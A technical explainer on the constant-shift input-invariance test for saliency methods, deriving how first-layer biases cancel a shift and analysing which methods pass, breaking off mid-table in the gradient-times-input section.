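# Input invariance and the constant-shift test for saliency methods

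## Saliency methods and the question the shift test asks

A saliency method scores each input feature of a model for its part in one prediction. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and the scores can be drawn as an image the size of the input, called a saliency map or heatmap. Engineers use these maps to see what a neural network has learned to rely on. Many saliency methods exist, and they often produce different maps for the same prediction.

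Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues at Google Brain and the Technical University of Berlin proposed a simple check in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017). They added the same constant to every input of a network, adjusted the network so that all its predictions stayed the same, and tested whether the explanations also stayed the same. With several popular methods, the explanations changed.

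### Maps without an answer key

MNIST is a standard dataset of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. A classifier for it takes an image's 784 pixel values and returns ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9. If the image shows a seven and the classifier works, the score for "7" is the highest. A saliency method takes the classifier and that image and returns a map of 784 numbers, each estimating how much one pixel mattered to the score for "7". *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) describes such maps as post-hoc explanations, meaning that the method works on an already trained classifier without changing it.

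A saliency map that looks right to a viewer may not show what the network uses. A viewer who approves of a map because it highlights the strokes of a seven is comparing it with how a person recognises a seven, and the network may do it differently. Suppose a classifier of chest X-rays has learned to read a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its films. A faithful map would highlight the label, and a radiologist might well conclude that the map was broken, even though the fault was in the classifier.

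Kindermans and colleagues say saliency maps are hard to evaluate because confirming that a map is correct requires knowing how the classifier arrived at its score, and anyone who knew that would have little use for the map. One way around this is to use artificial cases where the answer is known. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar designed a synthetic benchmark that lets them control how complex the model's reasoning is and compare each map with a known answer. Existing methods showed significant limitations on it. Such results apply to a real classifier only to the extent that it resembles the artificial ones.

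Researchers have also devised metrics that score a map's fidelity to a real classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* reports that the literature calculates these metrics with little consistency, and shows that the differences can significantly change the measured fidelity. A later workshop paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describes evaluation without ground truth as a long-standing challenge.

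Much of the work on saliency methods tests necessary properties, which are properties that any correct explanation would have. A method that lacks one is faulty, just as a bathroom scale is faulty if it shows 70 kilograms and a moment later 74 for the same person, and we can know this without knowing the person's weight. A scale that shows 74 twice may still be wrong both times, so passing a test counts for less than failing it. Researchers often call these properties axioms, but each one rests on an argument that a correct explanation must have it, and people can dispute that argument.

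### Weights, biases and gradients

The shift test depends on a few facts about how a network computes. A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every one of its inputs by a number, the weight for that input, adds up the products, and then adds one more number, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network predicts well. A neuron's bias isn't tied to any particular input. It moves the whole sum up or down, which sets how large the weighted inputs must be before the neuron responds.

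The neuron next applies a non-linearity to its pre-activation. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a non-linearity, a stack of any number of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

A ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5 has a pre-activation of 6 − 1 + 0.5 = 5.5 for the input (3, 1), so it outputs 5.5. For the input (0, 1), the pre-activation is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so it outputs 0.

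The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each input. Each number is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. At (3, 1) the gradient of this neuron is (2, −1), so raising the first input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2. At (0, 1) the gradient is (0, 0), because a slight change to either input leaves the pre-activation negative and the output at zero. The gradient therefore depends on the input as well as on the weights. For a whole network, software computes the gradient by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to the input, layer by layer. Several saliency methods modify this backward pass.

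### Three families of methods

Kindermans and colleagues sort saliency methods into gradients, signal methods and attribution methods. The families differ in what they take "mattering" to mean.

A gradient map is the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. It shows how fast the score for "7" would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. It measures sensitivity, so a pixel can have a large gradient while contributing nothing to the current score.

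Signal methods, such as DeConvNet, guided backpropagation and PatternNet, aim to isolate the input patterns that stimulate neurons in the higher layers. They try to leave out the parts of the input that those neurons ignore.

Attribution methods divide the output score among the input features. The paper's examples are integrated gradients and Deep Taylor Decomposition. Unlike gradients, these methods require completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the output, or to its difference from the output at a baseline. A baseline is an input that the method uses for comparison, such as an image of zeros.

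The neuron with weights 2 and −1 shows the difference. Its output is 5.5 at (3, 1) and 0.5, the bias, at the baseline (0, 0). Scores of 6 for the first input and −1 for the second are complete because they add up to 5, the difference between the two outputs. The entries of the gradient, (2, −1), add up to 1. This is not an error, because the gradient is not meant to divide up the output.

Outside this classification, writers commonly call any saliency method an "attribution method" and use "attribution" for the scores it produces. SmoothGrad, which the paper also tests, fits none of the three families because it is applied on top of another method. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the underlying method on each copy and averages the maps.

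Implementation invariance is an axiom about pairs of networks, whereas completeness is a property of a single map. It requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. Kindermans and colleagues take it from the 2017 paper by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan that introduced integrated gradients. For example, one network might compute 2x directly, and another might compute ReLU(2x) − ReLU(−2x), which equals 2x for every x. The second network is more complicated inside, but both give the same output for every input, so the axiom requires their attributions to match.

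Implementation invariance applies only to networks whose outputs agree on every input. Two networks can give the same outputs for the same pictures but take those pictures in different numerical encodings. Given the same list of 784 numbers, they will generally return different scores, so implementation invariance does not apply to them. Kindermans and colleagues proposed a second invariance axiom that covers such pairs.

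### One picture, two encodings

Image files usually store a grey level as a whole number from 0 to 255. Before training, an engineer rescales these numbers, and there is more than one reasonable way to do it. An engineer can code MNIST pixels from 0 to 1, so that the black background is 0 and the white stroke is 1, or from −1 to 0, so that the background is −1 and the stroke is 0. The second code is the first with 1 subtracted from every pixel. This subtraction loses no information, and a person viewing the picture on a screen would see no difference.

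The choice between the two codes need not affect the predictions either. A network that works on the first code can be converted to the second by changing only the biases of the first layer, adjusting each one to cancel the subtraction's effect on its neuron's weighted sum. Kindermans and colleagues did this with an MNIST classifier trained on pixels from 0 to 1. Both versions give the same answer for every picture, so they have the same accuracy, 98.3%.

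The number zero, however, stands for background in one code and for stroke in the other. If any step of a saliency method takes zero to mean that nothing is there, the method will treat different parts of the same seven as absent depending on a file-handling decision that had no effect on the classifier.

Some notation makes the requirement exact. Call the fixed vector added to every input in the dataset the constant shift, m. In the MNIST case every entry of m is −1, which makes the shift uniform; a shift whose entries differ from pixel to pixel is non-uniform. Call the network trained on the original data f1, the original network. The compensated network, f2, has the weights of f1 and a first-layer bias changed so that

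f2(x + m) = f1(x) for every x.

As Kindermans and colleagues define it, input invariance requires a saliency method to be exactly as sensitive to transformations of the input as the model is. The model's predictions do not respond to the shift once the bias has made up for it, so the explanation should not respond either. Writing A(f, x) for the attribution that a method A gives to a network f at an input x, the requirement for a constant shift is

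A(f1, x) = A(f2, x + m).

The left side is the explanation of the original network's prediction for a picture, and the right side is the explanation of the compensated network's prediction for the same picture in the other code. For an MNIST image, each side is a list of 784 numbers, and the two lists should agree entry by entry. Kindermans and colleagues checked this by comparing the two heatmaps side by side.

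The sentence behind the equation refers to "transformations of the input", which could include a change of contrast, a rotation or much else, but the equation covers only the addition of a constant. The paper acknowledges this and claims only to have found at least one transformation that disrupts numerous methods. Some methods also need a baseline in addition to the network and the picture, and A(f2, x + m) does not specify whether the baseline should move by m as well. Under a rival requirement, affine scale invariance, the input, baseline and model all change units together, and a method can meet this requirement while failing the shift test.

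In the shift test, the explanation should stay the same, unlike in the weight-randomisation test of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), where replacing a network's learned weights with random ones should change it.

Kindermans and colleagues gave two reasons why a disagreement over pixel codes matters, even though a team normally picks one code and keeps to it. First, anyone who prepares the data can choose the shift on purpose. They drew a cat by hand and built from it a shift that made a cat visible in the explanations of an MNIST digit. Second, although a person would spot the cat at once, they saw no clear way to catch deliberate or accidental distortions with audio or text, where one cannot judge a map by looking at it. I think the accidental case is more important for most users, because preprocessing is routine and few people would think to ask whether it had altered an explanation.

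### Publication history

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) first appeared on the preprint server arXiv, with a submission date of 2 November. Google's entry for the paper (2017) lists it at a workshop of that year's NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. The group also submitted it to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. That year's list of papers, ICLR (2018), does not include it, so either the reviewers rejected it as a conference paper or the group withdrew it. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2019) then published it as a chapter in Springer's *Explainable AI*, on pages 267 to 280.

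The same ICLR list does include *Learning how to explain neural networks*, the paper that introduced PatternNet and PatternAttribution. Six of the shift paper's eight authors also co-wrote it. PatternAttribution is the only attribution method in the shift paper's experiments that passes under every shift they tried. The overlap does not weaken the results, which anyone can check with algebra, but it does mean that the same group proposed both the requirement and a method that meets it.

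## How the first-layer bias cancels the shift

Kindermans and colleagues trained only the original network in the shift test. They made the compensated network from it by calculating new first-layer biases with a formula.

### The new bias

Take one neuron in the first layer of the original network f1. Write w for its list of weights and w·x for its weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … The pre-activation is

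z = w·x + b1,

where b1 is the neuron's bias in f1. (The number after b refers to the network, unlike the small number in x₁, which refers to an input.) If the constant shift m goes into the input and nothing else changes, the neuron computes

w·(x + m) + b1 = w·x + w·m + b1.

The result is off by w·m. That number depends on the neuron's weights and on the shift, and neither varies from one picture to the next, so the error is the same for every picture. A bias is also a number that the neuron adds for every picture, which is why it can remove the error. In the compensated network f2 the neuron has the bias

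b2 = b1 − w·m,

and for the shifted input it computes

w·(x + m) + b2 = w·x + w·m + b1 − w·m = w·x + b1 = z.

Each neuron has its own weights, so it needs its own correction. The paper's text describes this step as adding the mean shift to the biases, which is imprecise because m has one entry per pixel and a bias is a single number. The formula below that sentence correctly subtracts w·m, and Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, uses the same formula. For MNIST, every entry of m is −1, so w·m is minus the sum of the neuron's weights, and b2 is b1 plus that sum.

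The later layers need no correction. Each z in the first layer is unchanged, so the first layer's outputs are unchanged too. The second layer receives only these outputs, and its weights and biases have not changed, so its outputs also stay the same. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the ten class scores. It holds for any non-linearity that takes z as its input, not just the ReLU.

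The gradient of a class score with respect to the input is also the same for f2 at x + m as for f1 at x. By the chain rule, this gradient is a sum over the first-layer neurons, where each term is the neuron's weights multiplied by the rate at which the score changes with that neuron's z. The weights are identical in the two networks. The rate depends on the later weights and on which ReLUs have positive inputs, and those are identical too.

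When the first-layer bias cancels a constant shift in the input, the network's predictions, weights and input gradients stay the same. Other changes to the input encoding do not have this property. If an engineer doubled every pixel value, the network could keep its predictions by halving its first-layer weights, but its input gradients would then be half as large.

### Same predictions, different functions

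The whole construction fits in one line:

f2(x) = f1(x − m).

For any input x, f2 returns f1(x − m). Replacing x with x + m gives f2(x + m) = f1(x), the condition that defines the compensated network. The equation holds for every possible input, including those that no photograph or scan would produce. This matters because several saliency methods run the network on artificial inputs, such as a baseline.

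f1 and f2 have identical weights and make identical predictions for corresponding pictures, but they are different functions of their input. With the MNIST shift of −1, for example, f2 gives an all-zero input the same scores that f1 gives a completely white image. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* nevertheless describes the pair at one point as having "an identical f(x)".

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, repeated the construction on MNIST and arrived at a similar equation by a different route. Tan plotted the entropy of a network's predictions for inputs in which every pixel has the same value. Entropy is high when the network spreads its confidence over many classes and low when it settles on one. After a uniform shift of size Aₛ, the entropy curve H became

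H_U(x) = H(x − Aₛ),

which is the old curve moved sideways by the size of the shift. A cross-shaped shift, however, severely distorted the curve, and Tan concluded that a network that has undergone a non-uniform shift can be treated as an entirely new one.

For a fully connected network, the equation f2(x) = f1(x − m) holds whatever pattern m contains, so that conclusion is wrong. The curve changes shape because the plot covers only uniformly grey images. Subtracting a cross from such an image leaves an image with a cross in it, so the two curves show f1's predictions for two different sets of images.

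### A network with two inputs

A network with one neuron and two inputs is small enough to check by hand, and it will serve for the other methods as well. The original network is

f1(x) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1),

the input to explain is x = (1, 0), and the shift is m = (−1, −1). The pre-activation is 2 − 0 + 1 = 3, so f1 outputs 3.

The weights are (2, −1), so the shift changes the weighted sum by

w·m = 2·(−1) + (−1)·(−1) = −2 + 1 = −1.

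The new bias is b2 = 1 − (−1) = 2, which makes the compensated network

f2(x) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 2).

The shifted input is (1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1). For this input f2 computes 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, the same output as before. Both pre-activations are positive, so the gradient is (2, −1) in both cases.

Running each network on both inputs shows how the two functions differ:

| Raw input | Output of f1 | Output of f2 |
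| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 4 |
| (0, −1) | 2 | 3 |

The two outputs of 3 come from the same picture, in its original and shifted encodings. The network outputs 2 if an engineer shifts the data but forgets to change the bias, and 4 if the engineer changes the bias but forgets to shift the data.

The two networks also match where the neuron is inactive. At (0, 2), the original pre-activation is 0 − 2 + 1 = −1. The shifted input is (−1, 1), where f2's pre-activation is −2 − 1 + 2 = −1. Both networks output 0 and have a gradient of (0, 0).

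The shift can also differ between input features. With m = (−1, 0), w·m is −2 and the new bias is 3. The shifted input is then (0, 0), so the output of 3 comes entirely from the bias.

The weighted inputs and the bias contribute different amounts to the output in f1 and f2. In f1, the weighted inputs contribute 2 and the bias contributes 1. In f2 with the uniform shift, the weighted inputs contribute 1 and the bias contributes 2.

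### The MNIST networks

Kindermans and colleagues trained a three-layer perceptron with 1,024 ReLU neurons per layer. Its layers are dense, meaning that every neuron has its own bias and its own weight for each of the layer's inputs. They trained it for 10 epochs, or passes through the training data, using mini-batch stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small group of images.

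The two networks share all 784 × 1,024 = 802,816 weights in the first layer but differ in its 1,024 biases.

According to a footnote, the networks' accuracy of 98.3% is below the state of the art, but the gap does not significantly influence the findings. Accuracy does not affect the bias compensation, because the derivation holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network.

Training a second network on the shifted images would have been a much weaker test. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input value it multiplies, so a background pixel contributes nothing to the change in its weights when coded as 0 but does contribute when coded as −1. The two networks would therefore generally end up with different weights even if they started with the same ones, and a difference between their heatmaps could come from the training instead of the saliency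 method.

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, also changed biases instead of retraining. They studied privacy attacks that try to reconstruct a network's training images from its weights, and they wanted to make the attacker's prior knowledge of the data less useful. For various shifts u, they subtracted w·u from every bias in the first hidden layer of a network that other researchers had trained on the CIFAR image dataset.

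The paper says it evaluates input invariance on MNIST with a convolutional neural network, but its next sentence describes the perceptron. The group very probably used the perceptron. Their later experiments add a checkerboard and a drawing of a cat to the images, and they say the cat experiment uses the same original network. A dense layer's biases can cancel those patterns exactly, unlike those of an ordinary convolutional layer. The paper does use a convolutional network, VGG16, but only to illustrate how heatmaps vary with the chosen reference, which involves no shift.

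### Convolutions and padding

A dense first layer can compensate for any shift m, because w·m is a single number for each neuron and the neuron's bias can cancel it. If the raw input also enters a later layer, for example through a skip connection, that layer needs a correction too.

A convolutional layer, by contrast, applies the same small sets of weights, called kernels, at every position in the image. Each kernel produces a map of outputs called a channel. The textbook *Deep Learning* gives the number of parameters in such a layer as (M²C + 1)·C_OUT, for kernels M pixels wide and high, C input channels and C_OUT output channels. The 1 is the single bias for each output channel. A layer with 32 kernels of 3 by 3 pixels, applied to greyscale images, has (9 + 1) × 32 = 320 parameters, and 32 of them are biases. If the output maps are the size of an MNIST image, each bias is added at all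 784 positions.

A single bias can cancel the shift if the shift contributes the same amount at every position. Take a one-dimensional kernel with weights (1, 1, 1), which sums three neighbouring pixels. A uniform shift of −1 lowers the sum by 3 wherever the kernel lies fully inside the image, and raising the bias by 3 cancels this. If the shift lowers only the left half of the row, the sum falls by 3 on the left and by 0 on the right, and no single bias can correct both. A kernel can happen to turn an uneven shift into a constant. The kernel (−1, 0, 1), for example, gives 2 everywhere on a steady ramp of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. But exact compensation would require every kernel in the layer to do this with the same shift, and there is no reason to expect that when the shift is a checkerboard or an image of a cat.

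Engineers often preprocess colour images by subtracting one value from all the red entries, another from the green and a third from the blue. This shift is non-uniform because the three values differ, but it is the same at every position. Except at the border, it therefore changes a kernel's output by the same amount everywhere, and one bias per output channel can cancel that change.

Even a uniform shift causes a problem at the image border. A kernel centred on the first pixel of a row reaches one place beyond the image, so networks usually surround the image with zeros, which is called zero padding. The padding is added inside the network, so it does not shift with the data. On MNIST, the zeros extend the black background in the original encoding but put a white frame around the image in the shifted one.

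For the kernel (1, 1, 1), the shift of −1 contributes −3 inside the image but only −2 at the edge, where one of the three places is padding. A row of five black pixels, with an original bias of 0, shows what happens:

| Pre-activation at position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted input, old bias | −2 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −2 |
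| Shifted input, bias raised by 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The correction is exact in the middle and too large by 1 at both ends. In two dimensions, a 3 by 3 kernel of ones gives −9 inside, −6 along the edges and −4 in the corners. On an MNIST image, 108 of the 784 positions lie on the border, and each additional 3 by 3 convolution can spread the discrepancy one pixel inward.

Such an error may well leave many predictions unchanged, so unchanged accuracy does not show that the compensation is exact. The class scores can still differ slightly, and some ReLUs near the border can switch on or off, which changes the gradient. A saliency method that satisfies input invariance could then appear to fail because the two networks were not properly matched. Padding in later layers does no harm by itself, because it surrounds the outputs of earlier layers, which are the same in both networks as long as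 the first layer is exact.

### Making the compensation exact

If the shift is uniform, the simplest fix is to pad the shifted images with the shift value instead of zero. At the edge of the row above, the kernel then covers one padded −1 and two shifted pixels, so the shift contributes −3, as it does everywhere else. Raising the bias by 3 is therefore correct at every position. A colour image needs a separate padding value for each colour channel. This fix does not work if the shift varies by position.

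To cancel a constant shift m, an engineer can add a first layer that subtracts m from the input and passes the result to the original network, whose padding and biases stay the same. This implements f2(x) = f1(x − m) exactly for every shift and architecture. Subtracting a constant does not affect gradients.

The drawback is that f2 now has one more layer than f1. Some saliency methods work backwards through a network, applying a rule at each layer. They may produce different heatmaps depending on whether the subtraction is a separate layer or part of the biases, even though both versions of f2 compute the same function. Anyone who tests these methods should report which version they used. Another option is to give the convolution a separate bias for every position, equal to the old bias minus the shift's contribution there, which keeps the number of layers the same.

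Some convolutions have no bias to change. This is common when batch normalisation follows the convolution, because this operation subtracts a mean from each channel and would cancel a bias anyway. It then divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned number and adds another. During training, the mean comes from the current batch of images. Once an engineer freezes the layer for use, it subtracts a stored running mean, μ. The shift adds w·m to the output of the convolution, so adding w·m to the running mean cancels it:

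w·(x + m) − (μ + w·m) = w·x − μ.

The layer subtracts its stored mean μ, so the correction to μ has the opposite sign from the correction to a bias. With the kernel (1, 1, 1), an input shift of −1 changes the kernel's output by −3, so a stored mean of 0.5 becomes −2.5. The stored standard deviation stays the same because adding a constant to a set of numbers does not change their spread.

The layer has to be frozen for this to work. Otherwise it would calculate a new mean from the shifted images, and each prediction would depend on the other images in the batch. The layer has only one running mean per channel, so it has the same limits as a bias. The border still has to be padded with the shift value, and a checkerboard still requires the added layer or a separate bias for each position.

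## Why gradients and guided backpropagation pass

From the first pre-activation onwards, the compensated network f2 at x + m has the same values as the original network f1 at x. A saliency method therefore passes the shift test if it builds its map from the weights and these values, without directly using pixel values or first-layer biases.

Kindermans and colleagues tested raw gradients, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet on MNIST with a uniform shift of −1, and each method gave identical heatmaps for the two networks, f1 and f2. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* attributes this to the fact that the methods depend entirely on the network's weights or, for PatternNet, on learned patterns. That explanation omits the on-off states of the ReLUs, which vary from image to image, but the conclusion still holds because f1 and f2 share those states too.

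### What happens at a ReLU

All three methods send a signal backwards from the class score to the pixels. The signal starts as 1 and is multiplied by each layer's weights. The methods differ in how they handle the signal at each ReLU.

For a raw gradient, the backward signal passes through a neuron if the neuron's pre-activation was positive and becomes zero otherwise. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*, which also requires the signal itself to be positive. A negative signal means that a higher output from the neuron would lower the score, and they wanted to exclude such neurons from the visualization. The older DeConvNet requires only that the signal be positive.

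| Method | The signal passes a ReLU if |
| --- | --- |
| Raw gradient | the pre-activation is positive |
| DeConvNet | the signal is positive |
| Guided Backpropagation | both are positive |

In the two-feature example, the pre-activation is 3 in both networks and the signal from above is 1. The signal passes under every rule in the table, and multiplying it by the weights gives (2, −1) for both networks. Guided Backpropagation keeps the −1 because there is no ReLU between the weights and the input.

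A network with two layers shows how Guided Backpropagation departs from the gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use

f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).

At (3, 1) the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, −1). The signal that reaches ReLU(x₂) is −1, so Guided Backpropagation blocks it and returns (1, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues count this as a fault because the output falls when x₂ rises.

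The shift test does not detect the fault. With m = (−1, −1), the compensated network is ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + 1) − 1 − ReLU(x₂ + 1)) and the input is (2, 0). The inner pre-activations are still 3 and 1, so the map is again (1, 0). Guided Backpropagation can also pass while revealing little about the prediction. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) proves that in a random three-layer convolutional network with enough filters, the method approximately reproduces the input image regardless of the class.

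DeConvNet was not in the experiments, but it must pass as well. In a network with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, DeConvNet also uses the position of each maximum. Those positions are the same in f1 and f2 because the first layer's outputs are the same.

Programs often process a gradient map before drawing it. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) discusses taking absolute values and capping extreme values at the 99th percentile. Both steps use only the map, so identical maps stay identical.

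### Patterns in place of weights

PatternNet runs the same backward pass as the gradient but replaces each neuron's weights with a pattern learned from data. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) motivate this in *Learning how to explain neural networks* with a linear model of two inputs. The quantity to predict, y, affects only the first input, while an unrelated disturbance affects both equally. The weights (1, −1) recover y by subtracting the disturbance, so the gradient is also (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0) because y affects only the first input.

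For a linear neuron with output y, the pattern is

a = cov[x, y] / var(y).

The covariance measures how each input and y vary together around their averages. Adding a constant to an input moves its average by the same amount, so the covariance doesn't change. The variance of y doesn't change either, since y is the same in both networks. PatternNet would therefore compute the same linear patterns from the shifted and original data.

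Neurons followed by a ReLU are less straightforward. For inputs that switch the neuron on, the paper uses the pattern

a₊ = N / (w·N), where N = E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y].

Here E₊ is the average over inputs with a positive pre-activation, and E is the average over all inputs. Because the formula uses both averages, N is not a covariance, and the shift changes N by m(E₊[y] − E[y]).

Suppose the dataset for the two-feature network contains (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 2), with pre-activations 3, 1 and −1. The average pre-activation is 1 overall and 2 over the two inputs that activate the neuron. The formula gives N = (1, 0) and the pattern (½, 0). After the shift of (−1, −1), it gives N = (0, −1) and the pattern (0, −1), so PatternNet would highlight the second feature instead of the first.

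PatternNet is therefore certain to pass only if f2 reuses the patterns stored for f1. Re-estimating the patterns from shifted data with the printed formula can change those in the first layer, but not those in later layers, because the inputs to later layers stay the same. Replacing E[y] with E₊[y] makes N a true covariance over the inputs that activate the neuron, and the pattern in the example is then (½, 0) both before and after the shift.

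Stored patterns would produce the identical heatmaps seen in the MNIST experiment. *Learning how to explain neural networks* reports that estimating the patterns for VGG-16 took three to four hours on four graphics processors, so reusing them is also the practical choice. PatternAttribution uses the same patterns, so the same caution applies to it.

### Networks with different weights

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* adds that gradients, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet "will not be input invariant" when two networks have different weights, even if their predictions agree for every input. This claim concerns implementation invariance more than the shift test, where the weights are the same by construction. It can be true of Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet, but it is false for raw gradients.

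A gradient depends only on the function a network computes, so two networks that return the same output for every input also have the same gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues make this point with the chain rule, which gives the same derivative whatever intermediate steps a network uses.

The earlier pair of networks, 2x and ReLU(2x) − ReLU(−2x), shows how the raw gradient and Guided Backpropagation differ. At x = −1 the gradient is 2 for both networks. In the second network only ReLU(−2x) is active, and the backpropagated signal reaching it is −1. The raw gradient multiplies this signal by the weight −2, which gives 2. Guided Backpropagation blocks the signal because it is negative and returns 0, although it returns 2 for the first network. At x = 1 it returns 2 for both, so different weights do not always produce different maps.

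PatternNet can disagree as well. Take a network that computes x₁ + x₂ directly and another that computes

ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂),

which is the same function. Suppose all the data are positive and the two features each have variance 1 and a covariance of ½. For the direct network, PatternNet gives (½, ½). In the second network, the neuron that copies x₁ has the pattern (1, ½), because x₂ tends to rise with x₁, and the neuron that copies x₂ has the pattern (½, 1). The output neuron gives each of them a weight of ½ in the backward pass, so the result is (¾, ¾).

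The result for gradients requires the two networks to agree on every input, including inputs that never occur in the data. For example, if a corner pixel is 0 in every image of a dataset, adding five times that pixel to a class score changes none of the scores for those images but raises the pixel's gradient by 5. The result also has a minor exception where a ReLU's input is exactly zero, because the ReLU has no single slope there and software has to pick one. If the software picks 0, backpropagation at x = 0 returns 2 for the first version of 2x and 0 for the second.

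### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is a popular method for convolutional networks that Kindermans and colleagues did not test. Its result under the shift follows from its definition. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, apply it to the last convolutional layer, whose channels respond to larger structures such as parts of objects. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every output of the layer.
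2. Average these gradients over all positions in each channel, which gives one importance weight per channel, αₖ.
3. Multiply each channel's outputs Aₖ by its weight, add up the channels and replace negative results with zero.

The map is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ). For VGG-16, it has 14 by 14 entries, and software enlarges it to the image's size.

If the compensation is exact, the layer's outputs are the same for f1 at x and f2 at x + m. The gradients of the score with respect to those outputs are also the same, because the later layers are identical. Both factors in the formula match, so Grad-CAM passes for any constant shift. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, passes too.

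Like gradient times input, Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by values, but it takes those values from inside the network, where the shift has already been cancelled. Applying the same formula to the input pixels would make the result depend on the shift.

Exact compensation matters here because Grad-CAM is for convolutional networks, where zero padding can leave an error at the border. In the earlier row of five black pixels, the original outputs were all 0, but correcting only the bias gave 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. If the class score is the sum of these outputs, the channel's importance weight is 1. Grad-CAM then gives an empty map for the original network but highlights both ends of the row for the network with only its bias corrected.

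### SmoothGrad and its noise

Smilkov and colleagues developed SmoothGrad because raw gradient maps tend to look speckled. They suggested that the gradient may fluctuate sharply between images that look the same to a person, in which case an average over nearby images would be more meaningful than the gradient at one image. For n noisy copies, the averaged map is

SG(f, x) = (1/n) Σᵢ A(f, x + εᵢ).

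A is the underlying method and εᵢ is the i-th noise image, with each pixel drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies.

If the underlying method A passes the shift test at every input, SmoothGrad also passes when both networks receive the same noise. Each noisy copy x + εᵢ is itself an input, so A gives the same map for f1 at x + εᵢ as for f2 at x + εᵢ + m, and the averages of these maps are equal.

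Kindermans and colleagues found that whether SmoothGrad passes the test depends on the method it is applied to. It produced identical maps for f1 and f2 when applied to gradients and signal methods, but different maps when applied to gradient times input. Averaging does not normally remove a difference that the shift introduces into every map.

Exact equality of the averaged gradients depends on using the same noise images for both networks. Take two noisy copies of the input (0, 0.9) to the two-feature network, where the pre-activation is only 0.1. Noise of −0.1 on the first input lowers the pre-activation to −0.1 and gives a gradient of (0, 0). Noise of +0.1 raises it to 0.3 and gives (2, −1). The average is (1, −0.5). If f2 received +0.1 both times, its average would be (2, −1), even though raw gradients pass the test.

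More copies reduce this random difference but do not remove it. The medical-imaging library MONAI and the saliency library from Google's PAIR group both use 25 copies by default. If each copy has an even chance of switching the neuron on, the first entry of a 25-copy average has a standard deviation of 0.2 around its mean of 1. To remove the difference, a tester should save and reuse the noise images, or reset the random number generator before the second run.

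The noise level σ must also stay the same. Smilkov and colleagues set it as a fraction of the input's range, x_max − x_min, and found that 10% to 20% usually worked well. MONAI computes the range from the input it receives and uses 15% by default. The explanation library InterpretDL also scales the noise by the range, with a default of 10%. A uniform shift moves the largest and smallest pixel values equally, so σ does not change. For example, an MNIST digit has a range of 1 in both encodings, so a 15% setting gives a σ of 0.15 in both.

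A non-uniform shift can change the input's range. The cat shift used by Kindermans and colleagues has entries between −0.3 and 0.3, so a digit's range could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 after the shift, and σ anywhere from 0.06 to 0.24. In the two-feature example, m = (−1, 0) turns the input (1, 0) into (0, 0). The range falls from 1 to 0, so f2 receives no noise and SmoothGrad returns its raw gradient. The maps would almost certainly still agree at this input, because the pre-activation of 3 is too high for noise with σ = 0.15 to switch the neuron off. They could differ considerably at an input near the switching point. Calculating σ once from the original input and using it for both networks avoids the problem.

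## Why gradient times input fails

Gradient times input is the simplest way to turn a gradient into an attribution. It multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of the matching input:

A(f, x) = x ⊙ ∇f(x).

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the class score at x, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. For a weighted sum, each input's score is wᵢxᵢ, the amount that input adds to the total. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) illustrates this with a linear MNIST classifier without biases. The 784 pixel scores add up to the class score, and nearly all the pixels of a handwritten 3 count in favour of "3".

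Kindermans and colleagues found that gradient times input produces different heatmaps for the original and compensated networks.

### The shift ends up in the map

The gradient of f1 at x equals the gradient of f2 at x + m, but the input that multiplies it has changed. Therefore

A(f2, x + m) = (x + m) ⊙ ∇f1(x) = A(f1, x) + m ⊙ ∇f1(x).

The map changes by exactly the gradient times the shift. In the two-feature network, the gradient is (2, −1) and the shift is (−1, −1), so the change is (−2, 1):

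| Network and input | Gradient | Gradient times input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f1 at (1, 0) | (2, −1) | (2, 0) |
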